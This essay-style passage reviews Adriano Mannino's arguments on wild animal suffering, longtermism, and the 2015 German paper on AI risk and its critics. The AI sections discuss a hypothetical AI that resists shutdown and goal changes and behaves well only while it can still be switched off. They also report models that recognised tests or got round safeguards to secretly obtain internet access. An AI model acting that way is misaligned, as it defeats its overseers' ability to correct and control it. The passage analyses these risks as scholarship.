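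Mannino uses arithmetic to argue that almost all wild animals die painfully very soon after birth. In a stable population, each parent leaves one surviving offspring on average. If a lioness has 20 cubs, about two survive and 90% die. A cod can have a million young, of which about 999,998 die. Biologists call species that have few young and tend them well K-selected, and species that rely on having many young r-selected. The r-selected species are much more common. Mannino argues that if a human population lived like this, everyone would call it a failed state.

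The arithmetic shows that the young die, but not that they feel pain. Donaldson and Kymlicka note that most eggs of many reptiles and amphibians never hatch, and an unhatched egg presumably feels nothing. It is also doubtful whether newly hatched fish can suffer, and the article doesn't argue that they can. Still, if only one in a hundred of the cod's young felt anything, about 10,000 would suffer and die for every two that grew up.

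Donaldson and Kymlicka's main objection is that intervention is reckless, because people have often meddled with nature and made things worse. Mannino gives three replies:

- The bad record comes from people who meddled for their own benefit. Nobody has yet tried careful, large-scale intervention for the animals' sake.
- Doing nothing also has victims, and psychologists have found that people underrate harm from omissions.
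- When almost every newborn already dies horribly, it is hard to make things much worse.

The first reply removes a piece of evidence against intervention but provides none in its favour. Mannino seems overconfident in the third, where he thinks the probability of making things catastrophically worse may be close to zero. By his own way of counting, a project that accidentally doubled the number of short-lived fish would double the catastrophe.

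In practice, though, he proposes a cautious approach, starting with a research programme in "welfare biology" and then a long phase of small trials. Larger interventions would follow only if the results justified them, and might include fertility control across species or a gradual shift from r-selected to K-selected animals. Brian Tomasik, whom he cites, argues in *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* that humans already change ecosystems on a large scale, so the choice is often how to intervene rather than whether to.

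Delon and Purves, in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, share Mannino's moral premise but dispute whether anyone can act on it. *Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026) responds with a precautionary case for intervention. Both sides take the suffering seriously. They disagree about whether biologists can predict what an intervention would do, which is the empirical question Mannino wanted biologists to study.

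Kymlicka also fears that systematic help would turn the wild into a zoo and end the animals' autonomy. In the interview he accepted that a hiker might make a noise to save prey from a predator. Mannino answers that someone who should save one animal should presumably save the next, so no clear line separates occasional help from systematic help. But some cases can be clear even if the line is not, and making a noise on a hike is very different from managing the fertility of a forest's animals.

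Mannino also argues from caution that even people who doubt they have a duty to help should admit they might be wrong. Failing to help could be a serious moral error, he says, while helping "is certainly no moral error". This is true of saving a child from a pond, but helping wild animals on a large scale could be an error because, as Mannino concedes, it would harm some of them. The 2014 GBS Schweiz post treated this point more carefully, comparing the side effects to those of diverting a runaway trolley, which most people accept, and noting that harming some animals as a means of saving others might be impermissible.

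### Suffering, happiness and future beings

Some ethicists give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness, and the strictest of them think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. Mannino ran an institute devoted to reducing suffering, but his own words don't commit him to their view. In the article, he asks whether the happiness of enough individuals can outweigh the extreme suffering of others, calls such problems highly controversial and sets them aside. He needs only the judgement that a population is catastrophic when nearly all its members die painfully at birth, which people on both sides can accept. He infers that shrinking such a population can be good. He would have had to answer the question if he were discussing elephants or lions, many of whom may have decent lives.

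The question matters even more for the distant future. In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit (2026) define longtermism as the view that an action's long-term effects primarily determine whether it is right. Longtermists argue that future beings count as much as present ones and may be vastly more numerous, so even a small influence on their lives could outweigh anything people do for the present. If happiness can make up for suffering, human extinction would be an enormous loss. If it can't, preventing the worst futures comes first, and a longer future isn't necessarily better.

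In his 2015 article, Mannino calls the suffering of wild animals a catastrophe that continues indefinitely, and argues that choices made today affect whether later, technologically advanced generations will try to end it. So he counts future animals among the victims and future people among those who could help, but he doesn't claim that the far future outweighs everything else. His essay for the Humanistischer Pressedienst is less useful here because its title doesn't show what he thinks became worse, or for whom.

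Critics of longtermism object that it diverts attention from people now alive. At Lumer's price for mosquito nets, the money that the EAS board allocated to its research institute in 2016 would have saved around 80 lives. Longtermists can reply that every donation leaves some other problem without money, and that a birth date is no better a reason to ignore someone than a birthplace. But a donor who gives future people full weight can still decide to buy nets, because researchers can count malaria deaths within a few years, while nobody can check what a paper written in 2016 will do for people in 2500.

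## Artificial intelligence as a global risk: the 2015 paper and its critics

Mannino's most detailed published argument about a danger to the long-term future concerns artificial intelligence. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Mannino, Althaus and colleagues (2015) urged politicians and researchers to make AI a global priority, like climate change or the prevention of war. Four of the six authors worked for the EAS. The others were Adrian Hutter, a physicist in Basel, and Metzinger, who had already written about the possibility of conscious machines. Eight professors, most of them computer scientists, backed the paper's core points, but the list of supporters doesn't show which points each of them meant. A professor of machine learning could have signed because of the safety rules and had a low opinion of the chapter on superintelligence.

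The paper came out on 12 November 2015, at the same time as the "Digital-Manifest", another German appeal about digital technology. Metzinger discussed the paper in an interview, *Fukushima der künstlichen Intelligenz*. The Effective Altruism Foundation published an English summary, *Artificial Intelligence* (2015), in December and has since marked it as out of date.

The authors begin with systems already in use, citing the stock market crash of 2010, when trading algorithms interacted in unforeseen ways and some shares lost over 90% of their value within minutes before recovering. A similar failure in military systems might be irreversible. The authors adopt four rules from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Experts should be able to understand how a system works and predict what it will do, early enough to intervene. The system should be hard to manipulate, and after an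 accident it should be clear who is responsible.

The 2015 paper cites a 2013 estimate that machines could probably do 47% of American jobs within 10 to 20 years, and it calls on governments to examine a basic income and a negative income tax. The estimate covers jobs that machines could do, which may be many more than employers will automate. The paper acknowledges that earlier forecasts of mass unemployment were wrong.

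### The long-term argument

The later chapters are about superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human intelligence in every respect, including scientific creativity and social skill. The authors consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their argument has five steps:

1. It is plausible that people will build superhuman AI this century.
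2. An AI can have almost any goal.
3. Most goals give an AI a reason to preserve itself and gather resources.
4. If the first attempt to give a superintelligence ethical goals fails, there may be no second attempt.
5. So costly precautions are worthwhile even if the probability of disaster is low.

For the first step, Mannino and his co-authors argue that evolution produced human intelligence slowly and without aiming at it, so engineers who are aiming at it should be faster. Computers also have physical advantages, since their processors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire and anyone can copy a good program. In a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, a majority thought machines would probably reach human level by 2050.

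The survey gives no such date for superintelligence. The German summary nevertheless calls it "wahrscheinlich" (probable) that by 2100 some AIs will be as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. The English version uses "plausible", which fits the evidence better. The paper's argument for how AI could go from human level to far beyond it relies on the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself, becomes better at improving itself and so quickly becomes much more intelligent.

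In the second step, the authors warn against assuming that a very intelligent machine would also be a good one. An AI pursues whatever its goal function specifies, and they point out that ethical goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. This point is weak support by itself, because developers don't pick goals at random. The authors make a better case when they cite two difficulties from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: programmers have to translate a complex goal into code without unintended results, and somebody has to decide which goal is the right one.

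Metzinger (2017), in *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, later illustrated the second difficulty by imagining a superintelligence that understands altruism, thinks more deeply than any human and concludes that a human life contains more suffering than joy. Its compassion could make it dangerous. Developers who want to give an AI ethical goals would therefore first have to settle the dispute about suffering and happiness that Mannino had set aside in his article on wild animals.

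The third step doesn't require malice. An AI whose only goal is to cure a disease can't do so once it is switched off, and it can work faster with more computers and money, so it has a reason to resist shutdown and seek more resources. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, since these may be as bad for the original goal as destroying the machine. The authors fear there may be no second attempt, because a machine with the wrong goals would try to stop its makers from correcting them.

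### What a low probability can justify

The last step is easier to judge with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and that a $1 billion research programme would reduce the chance to 0.9%. On average, the programme would save 8 billion × 0.001 = 8 million lives, at $125 each, while mosquito nets save a life for about $5,500. The programme would match the nets' cost per life even if it reduced the risk only from 1% to about 0.9977%.

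The result depends on how much the programme reduces the risk. If disaster were certain and research couldn't prevent it, the money would achieve nothing. The authors' principle includes only the probability and the stakes, so it leaves out the reduction in risk, which is the hardest number to estimate. In 2015 there was little experience to base an estimate on. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main institutes in the field had budgets of about $1 million a year each. Budgets this small suggest that extra money could make a difference, but small institutes also have short track records. The authors also had an interest in the conclusion, because they list their own foundation among the organisations that deserve attention.

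An obvious objection is that tiny probabilities would then dominate every decision, and money would go to whoever tells the most extreme story. Suppose the future could contain ten million billion people, and someone asks for $1 million to print a pamphlet that they say will reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. On that estimate, the pamphlet would save 10,000 lives on average, at $100 each, which beats both the nets and the research programme. But nobody can tell a reduction of one in a trillion from no reduction, and the pamphlet might just as easily increase the risk.

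The authors ask for action only if their scenarios have a more than "infinitesimal" probability. In mathematics, an infinitesimal is smaller than any ordinary positive number, so a probability of one in a trillion would meet this condition. They probably mean "negligibly small", but they don't say how small that is.

The pamphlet problem weakens the authors' principle more than their case. Their example with a 1% risk counts only people alive today, and nobody thinks it irrational to insure a house against an unlikely fire, so their case doesn't depend on the astronomical numbers. It does require that the risk be large enough to take seriously and that precautions noticeably reduce it, but the authors argue at length only that the risk is large enough.

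### Science fiction, slavery and the plug

The 2015 paper argues, in reply to people who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that even cautious assumptions leave a real chance of human-level AI this century. It allows that experts may be overconfident in their forecasts and acknowledges that a few researchers think human-level AI will never happen. But overconfidence is a reason to widen the range of dates, which leaves some probability on the early ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who rules the idea out completely, although it gives little indication of how large the probability is.

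The philosopher Alva Noë, whom Mannino and his co-authors cite, raised the opposite worry, that giving an AI human values would enslave it. They answer that nobody can force values on a mind that doesn't exist yet. In their view, there is no "ghost in the machine" with a true goal of its own, and whatever process creates an intelligence also determines its goals. They add that parents also shape their children's values, and should, and that an AI without consciousness can't be a victim of anything.

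Giving an AI goals is not in itself slavery, but some goals could still be wrong to give. Parents who raised a child to want nothing except to serve them would seriously wrong the child, even if the child never complained. Children can also reject their parents' values later, whereas the authors expect an AI to protect the goals it starts with. If the AI is conscious, its makers therefore bear more responsibility for its goals than parents do for their children's values.

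The third objection is that a superintelligence is only a computer, so people could always pull the plug. The authors reply that a superintelligence is by definition not stupid, and would behave as its makers wished until it could stop them from switching it off. They add that it might use unknown security holes to break into banks or nuclear arsenals and blackmail the world. The blackmail scenario is less convincing, because intelligence alone doesn't give a machine access to systems that are cut off from it. The point about good behaviour is more important, because if an AI has a reason to behave well while it can still be shut down, its makers can learn little from tests about what it would do afterwards.

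The headline of Mannino's Telepolis piece, as listed by the Parmenides Foundation, contains the same claim about the plug, but it doesn't show whether he gave the same reasons. He later wrote a chapter on AI's potential for crises with Mukerji and a third author.

### Machines that suffer

The authors also worry about harm to the machines themselves. A thermostat that fails to heat a room has missed its target, but nobody minds. Metzinger's four criteria describe what would have to be added before somebody did:

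- The system is conscious.
- It has a phenomenal self-model, so that it experiences itself as someone.
- It can represent violated preferences as part of that self-model.
- The self-model is "transparent", which means that its content feels irrevocably real and the system can't help identifying with it.

The third criterion makes a failure the system's own. In a German newspaper essay, Metzinger (2015) added that the system needn't fully understand its preferences. It only has to want a bad experience to end and not happen again.

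According to the 2015 paper, most experts agree that machines could in principle be conscious, at least if they are neuromorphic, with hardware organised like a brain, but disagree about simulations on ordinary computers. If a simulated brain were conscious, it would be terrible to make thousands of copies depressed in order to study depression. Because copying is easy, a small error about which machines can feel could produce more victims than any earlier moral mistake.

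They therefore propose that ethics committees supervise such research, as they already do for animal experiments, and that researchers avoid or delay creating machines that can suffer. The authors think that many sufficiently complex computers might one day suffer, including ones that aren't neuromorphic, but their committees would oversee only neuromorphic computers and simulated living beings. The summary narrows this further to brain-like systems that improve themselves and can very probably suffer. A committee would have trouble applying the last criterion, since the authors also call for research to find out which systems can suffer at all.

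Avoiding such machines might be harder than the proposal suggests. In *What If They Need To Suffer?*, Metzinger (2015) asks whether suffering is an accident of human evolution or a necessary part of any interesting intelligence. If it is necessary, nobody can build the helpful superintelligence hoped for in the proposal without also creating something that suffers.

### Cooperation instead of a ban

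Even so, the authors oppose a ban on risky AI research, which they consider impracticable and expect would quickly drive research into countries with lower safety standards. They are almost certain that economic and military competition will lead to an arms race in which developers neglect safety to save time and money. They propose international research collaboration modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Researchers who share a laboratory have less reason to neglect safety to beat one another. The authors also want funders to require applicants to describe the safety risks of their projects and the precautions they will take.

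The argument about relocation works well against a ban in one country but fails against a worldwide ban, because researchers would have nowhere to go. A worldwide ban would require nearly every capable country to agree, but a shared laboratory would need much the same agreement to end the race. CERN is also an easy precedent, since nobody expects research on the Higgs boson to bring military or commercial dominance. The laboratory's one advantage is that it could do useful work with half the world as members, while a ban that half the world ignored might leave the field to the least careful developers.

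Russell, whose work the 2015 paper cites, takes a position in between. He told Handelsblatt (2026) that a letter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, was not meant as a call for a ban. He thinks AGI should exist only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. Otherwise, he warned, people could have as little say over their own existence as chimpanzees have now. His condition would act as a ban until somebody met it, and he conceded that "safe" is hard to define for AI.

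### Critics in the German-speaking countries

German-language sceptics at the time were mostly answering Bostrom and the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. Some months before the paper appeared, Wolfgang Wahlster, then head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, told Computerwoche (2015) that the claim that AI could become independent and threaten humanity was science fiction. He said machines had not even reached preschool level in everyday intelligence, and none could teach a child to ride a bicycle. He had seen the field go through several rounds of hype and disappointment and thought another bubble was forming around machine learning.

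Wahlster and the six authors agreed about more than the phrase "science fiction" suggests. He worried about programming errors, criminals and cyberattacks, and he wanted systems to explain their recommendations so that people could reject them. He was more cautious than they were about IBM's medical system Watson. They praised it as partly better than doctors at diagnosis, while Wahlster, who had led one of Watson's predecessor projects, warned against treating it as an oracle. On superintelligence, he described what machines could do in 2015 and what researchers wanted from them, but neither settles what machines will be able to do in 2080.

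Psychologie Heute (2016) discussed Bostrom's warnings under a heading that called superintelligence an old horror vision. The idea is old, but its age is not evidence against the warnings. Introducing an interview with Karl von Wendt, a science-fiction novelist and activist on uncontrollable AI, Heil observed that chatbots such as ChatGPT had since brought the subject from fiction into politics.

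In Profil's *Sind wir den Maschinen ausgeliefert* (2025), the Vienna professor Sarah Spiekermann called language models "bluffers" that string words together by probability and can't think. Her claim is compatible with the 2015 paper's argument. The paper defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many unfamiliar environments, and a machine with that ability is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it thinking.

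AlgorithmWatch, an organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates the effects of automated systems, makes a more searching criticism. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but object to how effective altruists and longtermists calculate them. They argue that multiplying even a 1% risk by virtually endless future generations makes any present harm, including human rights violations, seem negligible. They add that the probabilities are falsely precise because they come from polls of experts about something that has never happened. They also think longtermists neglect dangers that are harder to model. For example, human rights violations could weaken a democracy, which might then be unable to cope with an existential threat.

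AlgorithmWatch's examples are MacAskill and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and parts of its criticism don't fit the 2015 paper. Mannino and his co-authors never multiply a risk by the number of people in future generations. They discuss a credit-scoring algorithm that discriminates against certain groups, demand clear responsibility for accidents and want the law to make manufacturers invest in safety. This is the best reply to AlgorithmWatch, because it shows that someone can worry about superintelligence and also hold companies accountable for the systems they sell today, often through the same rules.

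Loi and colleagues also complain that people who treat superintelligence as inevitable make it a fixed condition for every other policy, when it should be an outcome citizens can promote or avoid. This charge does fit, because the six authors do something like this when they dismiss a ban in two sentences as impracticable. They may be right about the ban, but they leave out the possibility that voters in many countries might prefer to do without superintelligence and act together to prevent it.

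### The argument in 2026

The first step looks stronger than it did in 2015. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. The authors' worry about tests has also become practical, because researchers have found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. This doesn't prove that such models are pretending to be good, but it makes good test results harder to trust. In August 2026, the moderator of *Große Sprachmodelle*, a German press briefing held by the Science Media Center, mentioned models that had got round safeguards and secretly obtained internet access to solve test tasks. These models had ordinary goals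 and sought extra resources to achieve them, much as the authors predicted in the third step, though on a far smaller scale.

A ban is no longer a fringe idea either. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), organised by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Russell set much the same conditions. The 2015 argument about relocation has less force against this prohibition than against a national law, because the statement doesn't limit it to one country.
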